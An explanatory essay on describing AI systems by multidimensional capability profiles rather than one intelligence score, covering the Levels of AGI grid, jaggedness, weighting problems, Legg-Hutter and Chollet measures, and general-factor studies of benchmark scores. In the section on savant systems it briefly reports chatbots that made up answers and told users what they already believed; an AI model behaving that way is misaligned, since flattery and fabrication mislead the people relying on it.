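# Mapping AI capabilities on many dimensions, and where current foundation models sit

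## What does it mean to place an AI system in a space of capabilities?

A capability space describes an AI system by several scores, one for each kind of ability, instead of a single number for how intelligent it is. Each kind of ability is a capability dimension, and the system's separate scores on all the dimensions make up its capability profile. The scores work like coordinates, so a system that is strong in mathematics and weak in memory sits in a different part of the space from one with the opposite strengths, even if the two have the same average score.

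Researchers want such descriptions largely because of foundation models. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced that term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for any model trained on broad data that people can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. The large language models behind today's chatbots are the best-known kind. The group, based at Stanford University, rejected the name "general-purpose model" because it did not convey that such a model is unfinished, a base for other people to build on. One of their examples was GPT-3, a 2020 language model that did a passable job on many tasks nobody had explicitly trained it to do. People have to discover what a foundation model can do after it is built, whereas the maker of a chess program knows its purpose from the start. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that the field had no clear understanding of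 what these models could do.

### Narrow and general

People used to classify AI systems as either narrow or general. "Narrow AI" meant a system whose intelligence is tied to a specific set of tasks. If the context changes a little, people typically have to reprogram or reconfigure the system before it works again (*Generative AI vs. AGI*, 2023). The opposite was artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces that term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001. The two categories were good enough for a long time because every system in practical use was plainly narrow and AGI did not exist.

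Chatbots made it hard to rank AI systems on a single axis. AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, beats the world's top scientists at that task but does nothing else. The ChatGPT of 2023 would attempt almost any task in writing but got many of them wrong. AlphaFold was the more advanced system if we judge by performance on its best task, but ChatGPT was if we judge by range. Both rankings are right, and a single axis can show only one of them.

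The second axis is generality, the range of tasks a system can handle, as distinct from how well it does on any one of them. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models were already AGI because they could discuss so many topics and take on so many tasks. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI", agreed that generality is crucial but replied that it must be combined with a measure of performance. For example, a model may be able to write code or do mathematics, but not reliably.

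### The Levels of AGI grid

Their own proposal is a grid whose rows are levels of performance, mostly set by comparison with people. The columns are "narrow", for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and "general", for a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They say that where they place example systems in the grid is approximate.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
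|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software, compilers | computing with people in the loop, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson; leading language models on some tasks | not yet achieved |
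| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | not yet achieved; this cell is artificial superintelligence |

Above the "Emerging" row, the percentile refers only to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's level is the one it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks, even if it does far better on a few.

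Both rules affect where Morris and colleagues placed the chatbots of their time. As of September 2023, they judged ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 to be "Competent" at some tasks, such as short essays and simple code, but still "Emerging" at most, including mathematics and tasks requiring factual accuracy. Their overall rating was therefore "Emerging AGI", the lowest level in the general column that counts as AI. Later papers do not always report this correctly. For example, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) says that Morris and colleagues placed the systems of the day at "Competent" narrow AI and at no level of AGI. The confusion probably comes from the table, which also lists leading language models in the "Competent Narrow" cell for the subset of tasks they did well.

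The grid is more informative than the old pair of words, but it leaves a lot open. Morris and colleagues define generality as a range, which is a matter of degree, but give it only two columns. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to this in 2025 and, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts, proposed five levels based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered. More seriously, nobody can yet test a system against the grid. Morris and colleagues ask which tasks should count, what share of them a system must master, and whether some, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory, but they don't answer these questions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades rival definitions of AGI against a list of criteria, gives the grid only a "partial" for testability because it comes with requirements for future benchmarks but no tests that anyone could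 carry out.

*Intelligence*, a chapter of an online AI safety textbook, helpfully compares the two axes to latitude and longitude. It also states that GPT-4 outperforms roughly half of skilled adults on perhaps 15–20% of cognitive tasks, but that figure is not in the DeepMind paper. Calculating it would require a count of all cognitive tasks, and Morris and colleagues think the full list is impossible to write down.

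### From two axes to many

The grid's two axes, performance and generality, summarize how a system does on many tasks rather than measure particular abilities, so systems with different abilities can share a cell. For example, two chatbots could both be "Emerging AGI" even if one is good at programming and hopeless at judging what other people know, and the other is the reverse. For most practical purposes they would be very different products, and they may also differ in how dangerous they are. Morris and colleagues remark that acquiring strong chemical engineering skills before strong ethical reasoning may be a bad combination. They wanted developers to publish the mixture of levels behind each overall rating.

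That mixture is a capability profile. People in the field call a profile jagged when it has high peaks next to deep valleys. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which scores systems on ten domains of human cognition, describes the AI systems of its day this way. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, point out that no person is equally good at everything either, so they measure each ability against human performance on the same task. On this view, a model is smooth if it is strong and weak where people are, or if it is ahead of people by the same margin everywhere.

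Their worked example has only two tasks and is meant to illustrate the method. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's scores spread. On the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 against a human average of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5, which puts it 1.99 standard deviations above the average. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points, which puts it 1.02 standard deviations below. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations above the human averages. It was better on both tasks and less jagged, because its score rose more on the weaker task than on the stronger one.

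### Comparing two profiles

Gemini 3 Pro did better than its predecessor on both tasks, so we can compare the two models without deciding how to weight mathematics against visual puzzles. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. As in an ordinary ranking, if A dominates B and B dominates C, then A dominates C. Unlike in an ordinary ranking, in many pairs neither system dominates the other.

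Three hypothetical systems are scored from 0 to 10 on reasoning, knowledge and long-term memory: A scores (9, 1, 1), B scores (7, 8, 2) and C scores (5, 5, 5). A has the best reasoning, B the most knowledge and C the best memory, so none dominates another. *E Pluribus Unum* (2023) explains, for the evaluation of recommender systems, that such a case has no well-defined "best" model without some further assumption.

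The usual further assumption is a set of weights. Multiply each score by the importance of its dimension, add up, and a ranking appears:

| System | Scores | Equal weights | Weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | Weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 1, 1) | 3.67 | 2.6 | **7.4** |
| B | (7, 8, 2) | **5.67** | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| C | (5, 5, 5) | 5.0 | **5.0** | 5.0 |

With equal weights B leads C by 5.67 to 5.0. Someone who needs an assistant for a project lasting months might put 0.6 on memory, and then C leads B by 5.0 to 4.2. Put nearly everything on reasoning and A wins. The scores are the same throughout. If reasoning and knowledge share the remaining weight equally, B and C change places once memory counts for more than about 0.45 of the total, and no measurement of the systems could tell anyone which side of that line to be on. It depends on what the ranking is for. (Whether a single ranking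 is a mistake in principle is a further question.)

Changing the weights does not affect dominance. If a System D scores (6, 7, 2), B dominates it, and no choice of positive weights will put D ahead of B. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) includes a short proof that any finite group of systems has at least one member that no other member dominates. Real scores carry measurement error, though, so two systems that each tie with a third may not tie with each other. If differences of up to 3 points count as noise, then 70 ties with 72 and 72 ties with 74, but 74 beats 70.

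### Dimensions, scale and reference group

The choice of dimensions can change how systems compare. B dominates D on reasoning, knowledge and memory, but if we add a fourth dimension on which D scores 4 and B scores 3, B no longer dominates D. In the jaggedness paper, Morris and colleagues describe three sources of dimensions. Theories of human cognition give a manageable list of perhaps ten to twenty, but may overlook abilities that people lack. Practical skills such as coding or writing are easier for users to interpret, but the lists get long. The European Commission's catalogue of occupational skills has about 14,000 entries. The third source is how people actually use the models, which policymakers may like but which will always lag behind events.

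The choice of scale is less conspicuous but matters just as much. Suppose that the three systems keep their reasoning and knowledge scores out of 10 while someone reports memory out of 100. C's profile becomes (5, 5, 50) and B's becomes (7, 8, 20), and C now leads B by 20 to 11.67 on a plain average, because changing the units has the same effect as changing the weights. Converting every score to a human scale removes that problem but creates others. Percentiles give the same score to a program that narrowly beats every human and one that beats every human by a wide margin. Standard deviations separate the two, but a single superhuman score may then swamp the rest of the profile. Morris and colleagues suggest capping scores at a ceiling such as three standard deviations, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

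A system's percentile also depends on the reference group, the people whose scores define the scale. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, propose measuring ten cognitive faculties on a percentile scale. Their reference group is a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions and with the same tools as the AI system. The Levels of AGI grid uses adults who have the relevant skill, so the group changes from task to task. A model that translates Hungarian as well as the median person who knows the language is at the 50th percentile on the grid, but it would be close to the top in a general sample drawn almost anywhere outside Hungary.

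The Gemini example has this difficulty. The mathematics baseline is an expert one, drawn from people who sat a selective contest, whereas Morris and colleagues describe the baseline for the visual puzzles only as the human average. Measured against ordinary adults, the mathematics score would almost certainly have reached the top of the scale. Some of the gap between 1.99 and −1.02 therefore reflects who took each test, and we can't tell how much from the two scores alone.

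## Why might no single score rank intelligent systems?

Anyone can turn a capability profile into one number by choosing a weight for each capability, but different weights give different rankings. This would be only a practical problem if one set of weights were clearly the right one. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that no set of weights is clearly the right one.

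They criticize what they call the linear model of intelligence, which gives every intelligent being at least a rough place on one scale. Narrow AI is near the bottom, human-level AGI is higher, and superintelligence, which outdoes people in practically every domain, is at the top. They see this model in Ray Kurzweil's prediction that narrow AI will gradually broaden, and in Nick Bostrom's account of machines that match one human, then all of humanity combined, and then far surpass both. "Linear" refers to the ordering, not the speed of progress. Even a prediction of an exponential "intelligence explosion" depends on the linear model, because only a quantity can grow exponentially.

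*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) raised a related doubt earlier. It calls it a fallacy to believe that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, and repeats the engineer Stuart Dreyfus's joke that this was like claiming the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The paper questions whether narrow successes lead to general intelligence, while Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to the scale itself.

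### The case against one scale

The "human level" mark shifts over time. People treated chess as a pinnacle of intellect until machines mastered it. The mark is also vague, because abilities can be combined into a single score in many ways. One model might use a weighted total, perhaps with a penalty for bad failures on important tasks, and give a system 3.56, but there will always be another model that is about as plausible and gives a very different score. The choice of humans as the standard is also hard to justify, since apes presumably have general intelligence too. People pick up language easily but have a small working memory and reason poorly about abstract propositions, so a human standard rewards what our species happens to be good at.

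Even a scale with no human level marked on it would depend on how its designer chose and grouped tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, and they call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. No finite being succeeds everywhere. A person would achieve very little in the deep sea, as would a language model on a server in the desert with no power. The possible goals and environments are so numerous, and people can sort them into types in so many ways, that nobody can count the dimensions without making arbitrary choices. For example, a test designer could treat spatial ability as one type of task or split it into navigation, packing and mental rotation. If every type counts equally, splitting it triples the weight of spatial ability relative to each other type.

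They also doubt that a single ability underlies intelligence. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it's not obvious why it should be grouped with solving verbal puzzles. Excluding vision from general intelligence, though, would leave out a large part of what most people's minds do.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". So some comparisons come out the same under any reasonable weighting, and their argument leaves room for a partial ranking. In such a ranking, one system stands above another when all the plausible weightings agree, and the remaining pairs have no order. This is more permissive than dominance, since a system could be slightly worse at one minor thing and still rank higher. But a statement such as "this model is now at human level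 overall" usually concerns a pair on which plausible weightings disagree.

### Savants and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), she uses "savant system" for an AI that has extreme capabilities relative to people but also significant deficits. Her examples were the chatbots of the time, such as ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Gemini, which could write a ten-page paper in seconds but also made up answers, told users what they already believed and occasionally behaved erratically. She still counts them as general intelligences because they combine material from different topics and kinds of input.

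Schneider does not consider these systems "strict AGI", meaning a system whose behavior on cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal human's. She doubts that developers will ever build one, because they would have to tone down abilities that are already superhuman, and nobody would do that just to satisfy a definition. Superintelligence could therefore arrive without strict AGI coming first, and people who are waiting for a humanlike machine as the warning sign may overlook the capabilities of existing systems.

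A defender of the linear model can accept all of this. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, hikers can take different paths to a summit, though all of them pass the three-quarter mark. Likewise, a system could reach human level overall with a very different mix of strengths and weaknesses. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel also deny that there is a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark for intelligence. They report that many autistic people find the idea of "savant syndrome" deeply problematic.

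Their own terms are "familiar" and "strange" intelligence. An intelligence is familiar to the extent that it resembles ours, either outwardly, by acting as we do on tasks that require intelligence, or inwardly, by using the same mechanisms. Dogs are more familiar than octopuses, and AI is the strangest case so far. "Ours" must also be specified, since a hunter-gatherer and a professor will find different things strange. The terms describe how similar an intelligence is to ours, not how smart it is.

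*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) had already criticized a similar label, "alien intelligence", as a near-complete dodge. The label is based on behavior alone, so it cannot distinguish two systems that reach the same answers by very different procedures. The distinction between inward and outward familiarity partly answers this objection. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel give no method for measuring inward familiarity, so for now we can't use their label to predict which surprises to expect.

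They also expect people to keep some advantages for as long as our architecture differs from that of AI, and they think savant systems are much likelier than a superintelligence that beats us at virtually everything. Their argument doesn't support this prediction very well, because a system can have uneven abilities and still beat humans on every dimension. In the two-task example above, Gemini 3 Pro was jagged but beat the human average on both tasks. Whether the gaps close depends on how AI develops, which we can't predict from the number of dimensions.

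### What one failure or one IQ score shows

A system that works differently from humans should be expected to fail in different places. For example, researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that no person notices and still make an image classifier mislabel it. Critics have taken these "adversarial examples" as proof that the classifiers understand nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel point to a 2019 study in which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the classifiers were responding consistently to features of the image that people can't see. Humans fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that we lack general intelligence.

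A high test score may not show that an AI system has broad ability. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests. In people, skill at such puzzles may go along with a wider set of abilities, but that link need not hold for AI. Legg and Hutter (2007) made a similar point in *Universal Intelligence*, arguing that a program could consist of separate routines for shape patterns, number series and verbal analogies, get a respectable IQ score and be next to useless for anything else.

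The advice to test a system broadly seems right even if intelligence is one-dimensional. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that if it were, a single egregious mistake would show that a system is nowhere near our level. That follows only if all systems also find the same tasks hard. Someone who believes in a single scale can allow for luck and odd gaps, and would then want many varied tests before placing a system on it.

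### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

The strongest case for a single score comes from people who tried to find weights that do not depend on human taste. Legg and Hutter drew on dozens of earlier definitions to define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite this definition as closely related to their own, but the two pairs reach opposite conclusions about a single score because Legg and Hutter add a rule for weighting the environments.

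In their setup an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of their examples the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and is paid if it is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one, but an intelligent agent would notice biased coins and change its guess. Universal intelligence adds up an agent's success over all such environments:

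Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ is one environment. E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
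- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a fixed general-purpose computer called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of program.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people say 10, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits those four numbers just as well and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight so that agents that prefer simpler hypotheses do better on average.

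The score gives sensible results in simple cases. Deep Blue, the chess computer, scores very low because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and the machine is useless in the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action earned the most reward after each observation scores higher. Because the score weights problems unequally, it also avoids an objection from the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that all methods do equally well on average when every possible problem counts equally.

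Nobody can compute the score, however. To find K for an environment, one has to rule out every shorter program. Some of those programs run forever, and no general procedure can identify all the ones that do. Legg and Hutter accept this in a definition, but for a practical test they suggest sampling environments and replacing K with a measure that also counts running time. José Hernández-Orallo had already done something similar in a test that used letter sequences.

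The choice of reference machine is a deeper problem. Changing machines changes K by at most a constant, because one machine can run a program that imitates the other. This sounds reassuring, but a constant number of bits in K is a constant *factor* in the weights, and a modest factor can reverse a ranking. Take just two environments, a maze and a card game, and two agents:

| | Maze | Card game | Maze 10 bits, card game 12 bits | Maze 12 bits, card game 10 bits |
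|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent P | 0.9 | 0.2 | **3.8** | 1.7 |
| Agent Q | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.7 | **3.8** |

(The last two columns are weighted totals in units of 2^(−12).) The two machines differ by only two bits on each environment, but that is enough to reverse the agents' ranking. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that such reversals can happen. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machines are simple, but did not prove it.

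Hutter later helped show how much the scores depend on the choice of weights. For any computable way of behaving, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs weights that heavily favor one environment, which gives no further reward once an agent departs from that behavior. Under these weights, AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score under the original weights, can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. With suitable weights, any computable agent can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. The paper concludes that the measure is "entirely subjective". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes that allowing only machines that are easy to imitate on an agreed standard machine just moves the choice to the standard machine.

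These weights are rigged, and no one would seriously propose them as a measure of intelligence. The theorem shows that mathematics alone doesn't determine the weights, but not that two *reasonable* reference machines would give very different results for real systems, which is the kind of disagreement Chilson and Schwitzgebel's Model X and Model Y are supposed to have.

The appeal to simplicity is questionable even if everyone agrees on a reference machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a motivation for the definition. One reason for doubt is that the razor is advice about which hypothesis to believe, and it doesn't follow that success in simple environments is worth more. A hospital ward would take a very long program to describe, so performance there would count for almost nothing. Legg and Hutter wonder whether humans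 would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms. Few people would use a measure that leaves this in doubt to decide which system is smarter, even if it is good theory.

### Chollet's alternative: how efficiently a system learns

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that most AI tests measure the wrong thing, because developers can produce skill at any known task with built-in knowledge or enough training data. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after 45,000 years' worth of play. Once the public could play against it, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. It also handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. A person who plays at that level must have learned the game using abilities that also apply to other tasks, but we can't assume the same of a program.

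He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified notation, his formula for a system over a chosen set of tasks, the scope, is:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (priors + experience) ]

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value we place on solving it. C is a curriculum, a course of training that gets the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability. GD, the generalization difficulty, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a good solution differs from what the system's starting state and the training examples already supply. "Priors" is the relevant information the system starts with, and "experience" is the relevant new information it receives in training. Suppose two systems reliably reach the same skill on a task with a GD of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. A test of final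 skill would score them equally, but if the first needs 0.2 of experience and the second needs 0.5, the fraction is 2 for the first and 1 for the second.

Chollet's definition gives one number for each choice of scope, task values and skill thresholds, and he says that the value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective". He also mentions efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk, any of which could be added to the formula but would need its own weight. The definition therefore gives a single score only after someone has made these choices, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think there is no single right way to make them.

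In "On the Measure of Intelligence", François Chollet deliberately chooses to measure intelligence relative to humans. He rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt at an absolute scale and argues that a human frame of reference is necessary, because human-relevant tasks are the only ones we can meaningfully assess at present. He considers human intelligence itself specialized. People are nearly optimal at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, but they do worse at finding the *longest* route than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. He in effect accepts the charge of anthropocentrism, which is reasonable for anyone who wants to know when machines can do what people do, but less helpful for comparing two systems that both go far beyond the human range.

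A real test can also only approximate the quantities in the formula because, like K, they depend on shortest programs. Chollet recommends comparing only systems that can learn the same tasks, reach the same level of skill and start with similar priors. A person and a model trained on a large part of the internet hardly have similar priors. Chollet designed his own test, the ARC puzzles, to control for this by relying only on knowledge close to what humans are born with, such as a sense of objects and small numbers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that such a test may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle.

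### When the weights stop mattering

None of these proposals delivers weights that everyone has to accept, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel seem to be right in principle. But their claim that a single scale loses a huge amount of information holds only "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak". If abilities rise and fall together, the choice of weights can make little difference in practice, even if it is arbitrary.

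We can work out how little. Take three abilities, put each on a scale with the same spread, and suppose that every pair has the same correlation r across the systems under test. Let one person use weights w and another use weights v, each adding up to 1. The correlation between their two total scores is:

[(1 − r)·Σwv + r] / √{[(1 − r)·Σw² + r] · [(1 − r)·Σv² + r]}

For the memory-heavy and reasoning-heavy weights of the earlier example (0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the formula gives:

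| Correlation between each pair of abilities | Correlation between the two total scores |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.93 |

If the abilities are unrelated, the two people are measuring largely different things. With a correlation of 0.8 between abilities, they would agree about most pairs of systems despite very different views of what matters, and would disagree mainly about close calls and the occasional system with an unusual profile.

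The evidence from humans supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel less than they suggest. They rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner for the claim that different intellectual skills correlate poorly in people. But Chollet, who is himself skeptical of a universal scale, calls it a well-known fact that results across all intelligence tests are correlated, and Legg and Hutter report that standard tests all measure approximately the same thing. This correlation is why a single IQ score can be informative about a person, even though someone had to choose its weights.

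A correlation between abilities in one group of test-takers may not hold in another. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who are good at running tend to be good at swimming and sit-ups as well, so a single fitness score is useful for comparing people, but it would stop making sense if the group also included a forklift and a dolphin. Similarly, a single score might work well for ranking language models built in similar ways, where a larger model may be better at nearly everything, but work badly for ranking those models against AlphaFold or a human being. We can learn how strongly AI systems' abilities correlate only from their test scores.

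## Do AI test scores reduce to one general factor?

Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 standard tests, or benchmarks, rank models. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. (Epoch AI's methods note swaps the last two figures, presumably by mistake.) If abilities correlate at that level, total scores based on the memory-heavy and reasoning-heavy weights discussed above correlate with each other at about 0.9.

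In psychology, a general factor is a single statistical variable that accounts for much of the correlation between different tests. Most studies find a strong one among language models. This factor describes only how the models in a sample differ from each other, not what they can do or how they compare with people.

### From a table of scores to components

The raw material is a table with one row for each model and one column for each test. Researchers first put the tests on a common scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Every column then has an average of 0 and a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1. Next they calculate the correlation between every pair of columns and arrange the results in a correlation matrix. A made-up matrix for three tests could look like this:

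| | Mathematics | Coding | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Coding | 0.8 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Knowledge | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 |

Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Here the best weights are 0.58 for mathematics, 0.60 for coding and 0.55 for knowledge. The resulting sum is the first component, and its variance, 2.40, is called the first eigenvalue. The three tests have a total variance of 3, so the first component accounts for 2.40/3, or 80%, and replacing the three scores with it loses a fifth of the variance. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those that don't correlate with the first. It accounts for 14%, and the third accounts for the remaining 6%.

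If every pair among K tests has the same correlation r, the first component's share is:

[1 + (K − 1)·r] / K

When the correlations differ, putting their average into the formula gives a minimum for the first component's share of the variance. Shares from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on the number of tests. With four tests, the first component accounts for at least 25% of the variance even if the tests are uncorrelated, whereas with 27 tests the minimum is below 4%.

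Factor analysis is a related method. It assumes that each score comes partly from hidden factors that several tests share and partly from something specific to that test, including measurement error, and it is used to explain only the shared part. The analyst can also "rotate" the factors, which means describing the same solution with different axes, and can let the factors correlate. All rotations fit the data equally well, so analysts choose the one that is easiest to interpret.

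Researchers also have to decide how many components or factors to keep. An old rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1. A stricter method, parallel analysis, shuffles each column of the table separately, many times, to remove any real correlation between columns. It keeps only the components whose eigenvalues are larger than nearly all of the corresponding eigenvalues from the shuffled tables.

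### Spearman's g and what might cause it

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single variable, g, to explain the pattern. The pattern has held up. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) estimate that human ability tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average and that the general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance. Researchers have also reported general factors in dogs, orangutans and deer.

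Most psychologists accept the correlations but disagree about whether g causes anything. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical regularity, from psychological g, a single mental capacity that would explain the regularity. Spearman thought of this capacity as a kind of mental energy, and Arthur Jensen thought of it as the speed or efficiency of the brain. One reason to take g seriously is that test batteries built by different people to measure different things yield g scores that correlate above 0.95. Another is that g strongly predicts educational attainment and performance at work.

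But Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities, and every test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 25 abilities. If each ability counts equally, the correlation between the tests is 25/50, or 0.5, which is close to the human figure. The first component of ten such tests would account for 55% of the variance. In a later theory, mutualism, a general factor also emerges from abilities that start out separate, but because they help each other develop, as when a child with a larger vocabulary finds it easier to learn everything else.

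So we would expect a large first component if all the tests depend on one ability, but also if they depend on overlapping sets of many abilities. The same is true for language models.

### One factor, two or three?

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analyzed the scores of 29 models of the GPT-3 generation on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of language tasks. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modeling (predicting the next piece of a text). The factors accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, for a total of 82% (the difference is due to rounding). The three-factor solution fit the data poorly by the usual standards, as expected with barely more models than tasks, but a second analysis using a method better suited to small samples found much the same factors.

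Burnell and colleagues concluded that the abilities of language models are "not monolithic", but their data also contain a general factor. The average correlation between their tasks was 0.56. By the formula above, the first principal component of the same scores would explain at least 57% of the variance, which is more than Ilić and Gignac report for g in people. The three factors also correlate with each other, at 0.22 to 0.51. Human test scores are similar, and psychologists describe them with both a general factor and several broad abilities below it.

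The better evidence for separate abilities is that the factors respond differently to training. Models with instruction tuning, which is extra training to follow users' requests, tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modeling (−0.50). For example, one of the large InstructGPT models was 3.58 standard deviations above the sample's average in reasoning but only 0.47 above it in language modeling. BLOOM, which had no instruction tuning, was average in reasoning and 1.06 standard deviations above average in language modeling.

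David Ilić reported a single general factor in the same year, and then expanded the work with the psychologist Gilles Gignac. In March 2024 they collected the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were near-copies, so they removed models with almost the same scores, and then models with similar names and equal size, which left 591. The twelve tests covered reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialized knowledge. Models that scored higher on one test tended to score higher on the others. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, by Krakauer's account, and there was a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. The results were very similar with larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models.

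However, a strong general factor need not be *intelligence*. Gignac defines artificial intelligence as the capacity to complete novel tasks. If a high score comes from training on similar problems, as Chollet warned, it reflects achievement, like a good mark from a student who has studied past papers. Krakauer describes Ilić and Gignac's study as concluding in favor of achievement. Ilić and Gignac are more cautious in their abstract, where they leave the question "to be determined". They use the neutral term "artificial general ability".

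Their study also shows how subjective factor names can be. One of their tests is HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a scene, such as a woman trying to wash a dog that doesn't want a bath. Ilić and Gignac classify it as a test of fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Burnell and colleagues list it under domain knowledge in their table of tasks, but in their data its scores grouped with the comprehension factor.

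Newer tests have given broadly the same result. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a single general factor in the second version of Hugging Face's leaderboard. It also found an extra link between two demanding knowledge tests, GPQA and MMLU-Pro. Models that scored unusually well on one for their general level tended to do so on the other.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham looked for a second dimension in benchmark scores. He used benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, and estimated missing scores from the five most similar models. The first component accounted for about half of the variance, and the benchmarks that dominated it all had positive weights. The second was borderline in a parallel analysis. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating a computer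 and doing office tasks but poor at vision and the hardest mathematics. The top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the bottom five were all from OpenAI, so Burnham named the component "Claudiness".

| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | three correlated factors, 82% together |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | general factor, about 66%, plus a knowledge and reading factor |
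| Epoch AI, 2025 | those with at least 8 scores | benchmarks from 2023 onwards | first component about half, second borderline |
| Krakauer, 2026 | 19 with complete scores, out of 39 | 5, out of 14 | first component 90%, no second component beyond chance |

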